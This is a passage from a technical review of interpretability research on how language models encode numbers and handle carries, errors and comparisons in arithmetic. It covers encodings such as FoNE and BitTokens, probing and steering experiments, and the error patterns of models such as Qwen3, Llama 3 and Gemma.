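Adding circles based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference to accuracy. The period-10 circle already determines a number's remainders mod 2 and mod 5. Pretrained models have all three kinds of circle, and Zhou and colleagues believe that the extra ones make the encoding more robust. With only the circles based on 5, accuracy on addition was about 1.5 per cent, because digits such as 2 and 7 share a point.

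The researchers also tried an encoding without circles that represents 567 as the list [5, 6, 7]. Its best accuracy on decimal addition was 99.3 per cent after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE passed that after six. So a large part of the final accuracy comes from giving the model a whole number at one position with its digits kept separate. The circles make learning much faster and remove the last errors, many of which came from confusing 8 with 9.

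In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues justify FoNE partly by arguing that ordinary number embeddings mainly reflect how common each number is. That claim fits the LSTM in the training experiments better than Llama 3, whose embeddings identify nearly every number exactly. FoNE's clearest advantage is for numbers too long to have their own embedding. Zhou and colleagues left adding FoNE to a pretrained language model to future work.

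### Why multiplication is harder

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested FoNE in a more demanding setting. They trained small GPT-2-style models on ordinary text and several numerical tasks at once, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division.

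They trace this to the circular encoding. Adding 3 turns every number on the period-10 circle by the same 108°. Multiplying by 3 turns 2 by 144°, to 6, but turns 4 by 288°, to 2, the last digit of 12. Because the turn depends on the number, no fixed rotation can multiply every number by 3. According to Kreitner and colleagues, the network has to decode the waves into digits, multiply the digits, handle the carries and turn the result back into waves.

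This makes multiplication harder, not impossible. FoNE got 98.56 per cent of four-digit products right when a model had only that task to learn.

One remedy would be to encode a number's logarithm as waves. Multiplication then becomes addition, because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y, but addition no longer follows a simple rule. Kreitner and colleagues tried to give a model both encodings and have it switch between them, without success.

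They got better results with BitTokens, an encoding that doesn't use waves. It represents a number with the 64 bits computers usually use to store decimals: one for the sign, 11 for a power of two, and 52 for the digits in binary. The model also receives the bits of the number's reciprocal, which help with division. Small models with this encoding were nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division. But ordinary digit tokens did better than any single-token encoding at averaging several numbers. The researchers attribute this to the extra steps a model gets when it writes an answer digit by digit.

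Periodic features therefore don't seem to be the best way to represent numbers for arithmetic in general. They suit addition, and both decimal notation and ordinary text encourage models to learn them.

### Adding magnitude to the waves

The power of two in BitTokens is a rough logarithm of the number's size. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, add a logarithm to FoNE-style waves more directly. Their encoder computes

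vector(x) = W · waves(x) + f(log₁₀(|x| + 1)) + sign(x)

where *W* is a learned matrix, *f* is a small neural network and sign(x) is a learned vector for positive or negative numbers. The logarithm gives the model a coarse sense of scale, and the waves supply the exact digits.

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on addition, with and without this encoder, then tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. For GPT-2, they replaced the number tokens with the encoder's vectors and added a separate decoder for the answer. For the larger models, they kept the ordinary tokens and added the vectors to them. They also tested Qwen3 with Abacus, which labels each digit with its column.

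| Model and longest numbers in training | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | ordinary | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | encoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | encoder | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | ordinary | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | encoder | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
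| | column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The encoder helps every model at its training lengths and slightly beyond, but accuracy collapses on longer numbers. The column labels work best on the longest numbers, even though they contain neither waves nor a logarithm. Models may therefore need more help lining up digits than representing each number's value.

Barman and colleagues did not test the parts of the encoder separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the waves or the logarithm. Other changes may also have helped, since GPT-2's new decoder could look up matching columns of digits directly, and the larger models received extra training to predict sizes, columns and carries.

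They checked whether the larger models' extra training changed what a probe could read. In Llama 3.2 1B, just before the answer, a linear probe for the last digit of the sum was 12.7 per cent accurate after ordinary training and 84.8 per cent with the encoder. They conclude that better access to numerical information isn't enough for a model to add numbers of new lengths correctly. But the probe covered only numbers up to 999, so the last digit may have been much harder to read in the longer sums where the model failed.

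## How do models handle long numbers and carries?

A model writes a number from left to right, but the carries in a sum come from the right. This causes no trouble when the whole answer is one token, as in most of the experiments on helices and circles. In a longer sum, the model has to write the leading digit first, even though a carry from the columns to its right can change that digit.

Take 123 + 392 + 136 in a model with one-digit tokens. The raw sum of a column is the total of its digits before any carry arrives:

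| Column | Digits | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 + 3 + 1 | 5 |
| Tens | 2 + 9 + 3 | 14 |
| Units | 3 + 2 + 6 | 11 |

The model must write the hundreds digit first. The tens column is worth 1.4 hundreds and the units column 0.11 hundreds, so 1.51 arrives at the hundreds column. Only the whole part counts, so the carry is 1, the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651. In general, the quantity arriving at a column is

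q = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. The carry is *q* rounded down.

A rough estimate of *q* is enough when *q* is 1.51, but not when it is close to a whole number. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives the example 555 + 448 = 1003. The raw column sums, from left to right, are 9, 9 and 13, so together they contribute 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003 to the thousands column. Without the units column, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no carry, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last column of the sum.

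### A noisy estimate, rounded down

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that language models estimate *q* imprecisely and then round it down. They gave Qwen3 4B, which has one-digit tokens, 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers. Just before each digit of the answer, they recorded the last layer's vector. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no vector came after a mistake.

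In a two-dimensional map of the vectors at the fifth digit, the vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each cluster had separate bands for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Columns with the same raw sum lay along a path through neighbouring clusters. With a raw sum of 1, for example, the three possible carries lead to the clusters for 1, 2 and 3. Wrong answers mostly lay in the gaps between clusters, and in one test, 93 per cent of the errors at this position were off by one.

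In the proposed model, the network's estimate is *q* plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of *q* after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers noise that pushes the estimate below the whole number, which makes the carry too small. The second covers noise that pushes it up to the next one. With σ = 0.05, the chance of an error is practically zero at *q* = 1.51, about 2 per cent at 1.10 and 48 per cent at 1.003. Errors should therefore cluster near whole numbers.

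The formula fitted the rate of off-by-one errors with an R² of 0.80 and a best-fit σ of about 0.05. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with an R² of about 0.7. Qwen3 4B's estimate became noisier when it had more numbers to add, with σ rising to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At a σ of 0.25, the formula predicts errors nearly 5 per cent of the time even halfway between whole numbers.

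The formula seems to describe where errors occur better than how often they occur. If the fractional parts of *q* are spread evenly, σ = 0.05 gives a wrong carry about 4 per cent of the time, and about two thirds of the 10-digit sums should be entirely correct. In a later test on the same kind of problem, Qwen3 4B got only 28 per cent right. The noise may produce large errors more often than a normal distribution would, or some of the failures may have another cause.

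### Correcting the digits

Wen and colleagues also used the model's vectors to correct its answers. One probe read the last digit of the raw sum from the vector, and another estimated *q*. If the model's digit did not match the raw sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimate, they replaced it with the digit the two probes implied.

| Qwen3 4B, three 10-digit numbers | Digits right | Whole sums right |
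|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 86.3% | 28.1% |
| Corrected, tolerance 0.1 | 89.6% | 32.4% |
| Corrected, no tolerance | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Replaced by a probe for the correct digit | 89.1% | 30.0% |

With the tolerance, the method corrected 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged. Without it, the method corrected 44 per cent but also made more of the right digits wrong, as expected if the estimates of *q* are unreliable near whole numbers.

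When the researchers combined the raw-sum probe's output with the true carry, 96.0 per cent of digits were correct. When they combined the carry probe's output with the true raw sum, only 90.5 per cent were correct. The probes therefore recover the carry less accurately than the raw sum.

The improvement is weaker evidence for a continuous carry. The probes were small neural networks trained on the correct values, so they may have done some of the calculation themselves. A probe that simply predicted the correct digit did nearly as well as the two-probe method on Qwen3 4B and better on Qwen3 8B, where it got 64 per cent of whole sums right, compared with 57 per cent.

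### What the last layer can show

The map was made with UMAP, which is designed to keep nearby vectors together when it flattens them into two dimensions but can distort larger distances and shapes. The first two PCA components captured only 18 per cent of the variance and showed the ten digit clusters but not the carry bands. Another method that preserves neighbourhoods did show the bands. The ordering by *q* is not just a product of the map, because Wen and colleagues also found it when they measured distances in the full 2,560 dimensions. There, vectors with the same raw sum were ordered by *q* unless the sum ended in 8 or 9, in which case a larger carry takes the digit from 9 to 0.

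The choice of layer is a more serious problem. The last layer's vector determines the next token, so it should form clusters by output digit regardless of how the model computed the sum. A vector between the clusters for 4 and 5 could encode an estimate of *q* near a whole number, or the model may just be giving the two tokens similar probabilities.

The steering experiment has the same weakness. For columns with a raw sum ending in 3, Wen and colleagues pushed vectors along the line from the average for "carry 1, answer 4" to the average for "carry 2, answer 5". The model's answer switched from 4 to 5, and vectors near the boundary needed smaller pushes. But the carry and the answer change together along this line, so the push could have changed the answer without changing any representation of a carry.

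Earlier layers would be more informative. Probes could read the raw sum and the digit starting at about layer 24 of 36, while the output matrix could not read the digit until about layer 30. Information about the carry increased in sharper steps in the attention layers' outputs than in the MLPs' outputs, which suggests that attention brings this information in from the other columns. The researchers did not trace the circuit that does this.

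### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, offer a simpler explanation. In their account, a model predicts the carry from the raw sum of the digits in the next column to the right and ignores the columns beyond it. When it adds two numbers, a raw sum of 8 or less means no carry and 10 or more means a carry. If the raw sum is 9, the carry depends on the columns the model ignores, so it has to guess. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the account predicts that the model will write 3 instead of 4 as the hundreds digit half the time.

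The researchers first fitted probes to Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which have one-digit tokens, as the models were about to write the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes' accuracy never exceeded 24 per cent on the units digit but was notably better on the tens digit. The researchers then tested the models on sums with different kinds of carry, 100 of each. The table shows how often the models got the hundreds digit right. The noisy-rounding column gives the results of Wen and colleagues' formula with σ = 0.05, assuming random digits.

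| Tens raw sum | Carry from units | One-column lookahead | Noisy rounding | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | 50% | 69% | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 76% | 71% | 86% |
| 10 or more | no | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Both explanations correctly predict that sums with a 9 in the next column are hard. But the models do much better than a coin toss on them, so they must use some information from columns further right.

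This is hard to see from the headline figure in *The Lookahead Limitation*, which is a prediction that the first digit will be right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the measured 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. The prediction treats all 19 possible raw sums as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. If the digits were random and the models guessed on those sums, they would get the first digit right 95 per cent of the time. Sums of 9 come up more often than the calculation assumes, but the models also do better than guessing on them, and the two differences roughly cancel.

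The explanations differ most on sums that the table hardly covers. In 251 + 140, the tens add up to 9 and *q* is 0.91, so one-column lookahead predicts 50 per cent errors and noisy rounding about 4 per cent. In 251 + 150, the tens add up to 10 and *q* is 1.01, so lookahead predicts no errors and noisy rounding 42 per cent. Testing many sums like these would distinguish the two explanations. The contrast doesn't depend on σ, but the exact percentages do, and σ comes from a different model and a harder task.

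Errors in much longer sums don't settle the question either. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several large models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were in columns whose total, including any incoming carry, was 9 or 10. But a total of 10 can come from a raw sum of 9 plus a carry, which should be hard under both explanations, or from a raw sum of 10 with no carry, which should be hard only under the noisy-rounding explanation. Bie and colleagues did not separate these two cases.

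The lookahead limit causes more errors when more numbers are added together, because the carry can take more values. With three numbers, raw digit sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 all leave the carry uncertain. The predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 88 per cent for four numbers and 54 per cent for eleven. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy fell along a similar curve when the prompt included a worked example.

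#### Is this a limit of the architecture?

Small models trained only on addition suggest that transformers can learn to handle long chains of carries. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) analysed a model that handled simple carries but not long chains of them. The models in its successor, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, sort the digit pairs in each column into those that definitely cause a carry, those that definitely don't and those that add up to 9. They then use the columns further right to work out whether the pairs that add up to 9 cause a carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) links the difficulty with long chains to attention. In its small addition model, each attention head concentrated on three adjacent digits, too few for a long chain, but models with more than three heads added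 well.

Wen and colleagues examined two models of this kind. The incompletely trained model had paths between its digit clusters and made errors near whole numbers, while the clusters were more isolated in the fully trained model. A continuous carry may therefore indicate that a model has not fully learned to add. Larger language models may also look further ahead than Mistral and Gemma. For example, Gemma 4 12B has directions in its hidden states that encode the next digit before it writes the current one.

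### Can researchers change a carry?

Carries are easy to detect in models that write the whole answer as one token. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) found that probes on Llama 3 8B could detect the carries in three-digit sums from about layer 14, with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19.

*Modular Arithmetic* concludes that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. For 347 + 231 = 578, it replaced the activations of the neurons that control the units digit with their activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry. If these neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572, which has the new units digit without the carry, rose much more.

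In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change carries in Olmo 3 7B while the model wrote out its working. Probes could decode the carries, but pushing vectors along the probes' directions did not control them. Swapping a trained causal subspace gave exactly the predicted answer in 8 of 64 test pairs on the final model, and patching whole vectors never did. Dalton notes that the interventions may have missed the right place. The model could also have reread the carry from its written working.

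### A ring of carries in multiplication

The clearest evidence that a model uses a geometric representation of carries comes from a small model that multiplies. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With spaces between the digits, three runs got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of the products right. A single run without spaces got 1 per cent right.

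The model predicts each digit from the vector at the space before it. In the middle layers, these vectors formed a ring, and their position around it depended on the carry, which can be as large as 30 in this task. To test whether the model used the ring, the researchers replaced the vector at one space with one from another problem that had a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same raw sum. Replacing a vector for a carry of 10 with one for a carry of 5, after the fifth of the six layers, changed the predicted thousands digit to match the new carry 84 per cent of the time. In a broader test with other differences between the carries, the replacement worked 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

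Because the raw sums matched, the vector could have held either the carry alone or the raw sum plus the carry. The three digits to the left of the thousands digit were also harder to control. For two of them, the model first assembled the carry at the space before a neighbouring digit and later moved it.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because they give the model a separate place to work out each digit. Without them, the vector at one digit must both represent that digit and predict the next. But spaces also give the model more positions for computation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show that adding spaces would help a pretrained language model, which learned from numbers written without them.

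The remaining errors were nearly always off by one, as in Qwen3. A slightly wrong carry on the ring would cause this, but so would a slightly wrong angle on the circle the model uses for digits.

### Do the circles extend to long numbers?

Using probes on Mistral 7B, Levy and Geva showed that the digit encodings extend to numbers that span several tokens. A separate period-10 circle for each digit could therefore give the last digit of each raw sum, but not the carry, because 4 and 14 fall on the same point of the circle.

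In a single-token sum, the Clock's period-100 circle handles the carry from the units because one angle covers the last two digits. Llama 3 8B shows the benefit. It got at least 99 per cent of three-digit sums right for every kind of carry that Baeumel and colleagues tested. On six-digit sums, where it writes the answer as two tokens, its accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply if the carry started two columns to the right, as in 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds into the thousands.

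A wave could in principle also represent *q*. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the lower columns contribute 1.51, giving 6.51, or 234° on a period-10 circle. Every angle from 216° up to 252° would mean the digit 6, so a small error in the angle would matter only near a whole number, as in noisy rounding. No experiment has tested this in a pretrained model, and the last layer of Qwen3 4B gives it little support because its clusters for 0 and 9 are far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbors. The Clock algorithm therefore still describes only sums that fit into one token.

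## Why do models still get sums and comparisons wrong?

A model's wrong answers are evidence about how it encodes numbers, because each encoding makes some mistakes more likely than others. Suppose the right answer is 82 and the model's internal signal is slightly off:

| Encoding | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A number line | 81, 83 |
| Circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 72, 92 |
| A circle for each digit | 72, 92, 81, 83 |
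| Digits as unrelated symbols | any number with one digit changed, such as 52 or 87 |

### Why GPT-J is off by ten

In early 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the 19.5 per cent of additions of two numbers below 100 that GPT-J got wrong. In more than half of these cases, the model answered with a number. Of those numbers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found no evidence that missed carries explain why some of GPT-J's answers are 10 too low. A missed carry would produce this error, as when 37 + 45 gives 72. If that were the cause, problems whose units digits add up to 10 or more should be more common among these errors than among GPT-J's other wrong answers, but a chi-squared test showed no significant difference.

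To see how the model turns its result into an answer, they then took the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the logits and found that each typically raises and lowers the logits of numbers at regular intervals. The final logits for 0 to 198 also peak every 10 numbers, so the main alternatives to the right answer are the numbers 10 above and 10 below it. The logits tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which favours the lower alternative.

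A small tilt in the Clock's scores can bring one runner-up much closer to the top answer than the other. With four equally weighted circles, 82 scores 4, and 72 and 92 both score 3.81. If scores also fall by 0.01 for each unit the answer increases, 72 is only 0.09 behind 82, while 92 is 0.29 behind.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J builds the helix for the sum correctly but makes errors when converting it to logits. Their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against missed carries. Any model that is often off by ten must have high logits ten away from the right answer, whatever the cause, because the logits determine the answer. An error in the helix itself, such as a slightly wrong angle on its period-100 circle, would have the same effect. Patching a clean helix for the right sum into the failed prompts would help settle this, but their patching experiments used only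 prompts that GPT-J could answer.

The errors also don't show that a model represents numbers on circles, because any method that gets the last digit right and the size roughly right, such as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would tend to be off by ten when it is wrong.

### Errors in a single digit

Levy and Geva found a related pattern in 2024, when they asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums, each of seven numbers totalling less than 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, which was often not the units digit. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834.

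This is good evidence that the model doesn't add along a number line, since that would mostly produce near misses. It is weaker evidence that the model misreads digits, because the answer 823 could also come from a carry that is one too small, which Levy and Geva did not test for. An answer of 633 would need another explanation, because omitting the carry into the hundreds gives 733.

GPT-4o, a closed model from the same year, made too few errors on short sums to show a pattern. On sums of 15 or 20 numbers (the paper gives both figures), most of its errors were multiples of 10. Longer numbers also led to errors that were multiples of 100 and 1,000.

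Wrong answers do not always have just one wrong digit. In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on nearly every sum of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. It got only 1.04 per cent wrong, but almost all of those answers had the wrong hundreds digit and 66 per cent had the wrong tens digit, so most had at least two wrong digits. Gemma writes the hundreds digit first, and its later digits may partly compensate for an error there. If the correct answer is 402 and Gemma starts with a 3, 392 is closer than 302, although it has two wrong digits instead of one.

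Bie and colleagues found that with much longer numbers, models often add the right digits in the wrong columns, as if one number had shifted left or right. These errors have little to do with how a model encodes a digit or a quantity. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misplaced a number by three digits, the length of a full token. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which appear to use one token per digit, usually misplaced it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits.

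### Comparing numbers digit by digit

Levy and Geva also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. On a number line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 821. The error rates hardly followed this pattern:

| Digit that differs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Units | 6% |
| Tens | 3% |
| Hundreds | 8% |

The model did worst on the pairs whose numbers were furthest apart, which fits comparing digits better than comparing sizes. But judging by the counts, each pair appeared in only one order, so a preference for the first or second number could have affected the rates.

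### Wrong digits with the right parity

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five small models to solve 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four. When Qwen3.5 2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for random errors. For example, it might write a 4 or an 8 instead of a 6, but rarely a 5 or a 7.

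Bolton and colleagues connect this with periodic features that track parity. But a number's parity depends only on its last digit, so a period-2 wave over the whole number carries no information about the tens digit. The model might instead encode the parity of each digit separately, or it might track the remainder on division by 4, which is easy to find for a product. In 37 × 46, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, so the product leaves 2. It also ends in 2, and numbers that end in 2 and leave a remainder of 2 always have an even tens digit. A model that got the remainder and the last digit right could therefore answer 1722 instead of the correct 1702, but not 1712. The study examined only outputs, so it doesn't show whether Qwen does either.

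The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68 to 70 per cent, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. It also doesn't track accuracy, since Qwen3.5 0.8B got more products right than the 2B model. In the highest columns of the longest products, the errors of Qwen3.5 2B were mostly off by one instead. The noisy-rounding formula that Wen and colleagues used for carries in long sums fit the results for two-digit products less well than a flat line did.

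### When the notations differ

Comparing digits doesn't work for "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", because the digits don't line up. In February 2026, Yuchi and colleagues reported that models which made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation often got such questions wrong. GPT-4.1 got 94.2 per cent right, and seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got between 50 and 70 per cent.

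Accuracy here depends on how close the numbers are. When they differed by less than about 7 per cent, the smaller models were near chance even with several worked examples, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75 to 85 per cent right. We would expect this if models use a rough estimate of size when they can't compare digits.

Yuchi and colleagues first found that a probe could recover the logarithm of each number. They then trained a linear probe to identify the larger number using the vector at the end of the question. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the models' own answers, before and after fine-tuning.

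| Model | Model's answer | Probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average of all seven | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The gap between the first two columns is large, but the comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the model was given one worked example. Fine-tuning on the same pairs closed most of the gap. Some models also did not do the task as intended. Llama 2 7B always chose the position that held the answer in the worked example, and switched positions when the researchers swapped the numbers in that example. Its score of about 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence of what it can do with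 numbers.

The probe itself may do the comparing. If the final vector contains log *a* in one direction and log *b* in another, a linear probe can subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues partly checked this by comparing the sizes their earlier probes had read at the two numbers. That method did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15 per cent of each other. In four of the seven models, the new probe did much better on close pairs, so these models had probably done some of the comparison themselves.

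The last column comes from training each model on two goals at once:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The second term rewards vectors that let a probe identify the larger number. It raised average accuracy by 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, although Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. Clearer vectors therefore seem to help. The result doesn't show whether the original models had the answer and failed to use it. This is also unclear for Cacioli's models, which represented durations and lengths in a neat order but compared them at chance.

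### Can a probe find the right answer when the model is wrong?

Sun and colleagues tested this on the hundreds digit of three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. They collected 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on the vector at the equals sign. In the last layers, one set of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct digit with over 90 per cent accuracy. A probe that copied the model's answer would have found the correct digit only about 50 per cent of the time, so the vector must contain more information than that answer.

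To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained more probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers. These were 88 to 100 per cent accurate, yet no probe could find the correct sum that early. So having the two numbers in the vector isn't enough for a probe to add them.

This shows that the probe doesn't compute the whole sum, but it could still be finishing a sum that the model has partly computed. By the last layers, the vector may contain the raw sum of the hundreds digits and an uncertain estimate of the carry, and a probe could combine these better than the model does. Sun and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result.

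They also trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, and the best were about 95 per cent accurate on a set in which half the answers were wrong. In ordinary use, Gemma gets about 104 of every 10,000 such sums wrong. A probe that is 95 per cent accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch about 99 of these errors, but would also flag about 495 correct answers as wrong.

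Errors are more common in word problems, so an error detector is more useful there. Sun and colleagues applied one, trained only on plain sums, to 685 steps of written working. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 21 of the wrong ones (11.8 per cent), and with most wordings of the request it left all the right ones unchanged. The best detector's accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the working had no fixed format.

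### Noisy encoding or poor readout?

If the model's representation of the answer is noisy, cleaning it up should correct the output. If the representation is good and later layers read it badly, cleaning it up should change little. Štefánik and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. For each number *y*, they constructed a vector e_y that their sinusoidal probe read clearly as *y*. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed in the vector for the right one:

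new vector = α · h + (1 − α) · e_y

With the best layer and the best α, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors. Later layers can therefore use a clean answer in many of the failures, which suggests that noisy encoding caused those errors. In the other cases, a clean answer wasn't enough. These figures may overstate how often later layers can use a clean answer, because an edit in a late layer may come close to writing the output directly. The method is not a practical way to correct a model, because the researchers had to know the right answer in advance.

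In a second experiment, Štefánik and colleagues removed layers after which the vectors fitted the probe's pattern less well. Accuracy on multiplication and division improved in four of six cases, so some later layers seem to introduce errors into results that earlier layers had computed correctly.

Their probes also found the correct answer in at least one layer for 56.8 per cent of subtraction errors, 26.3 per cent of multiplication errors and 94.4 per cent of division errors. Counting a success in any layer gives the probe many chances to be right. The division figure is especially hard to interpret because the model got only 5.9 per cent of divisions right, yet subtracted almost perfectly. It may have had trouble with the form of the answer more than with dividing.

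Noise can also enter at the start, in the number embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues attribute a large part of the errors in elementary arithmetic to imprecision in these embeddings, although correcting four irregular ones had only a modest effect.

### Error rates in 2026

Small models still make many mistakes without tools. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues reported that their five models got 25 to 61 per cent of the products right. The choice of problems matters as much as the model. In November 2026, Dalton reported that three versions of Olmo 3 7B correctly answered 96.8 to 100 per cent of sums with long chains of carries, but 65.6 to 73.8 per cent of sums whose digits suggested a long chain but didn't form one. These figures combine answer-only prompts with prompts that allowed written reasoning, so they don't show how much the reasoning helped.

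Models can still get sums wrong when they write out their reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 tests, Gemma 2 2B got 98.6 per cent of isolated three-digit sums right, but only 94.1 per cent of the correctly formatted sums it wrote while working through word problems. Those problems often involve running totals above 1,000, which may explain some of the difference.

The larger models that Bie and colleagues tested in a February 2026 paper date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. When asked to write just the answer, all the larger models tested became much less accurate as the numbers grew towards 100 digits, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python program. Its remaining errors came from not running the program or from copying the result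 incorrectly.
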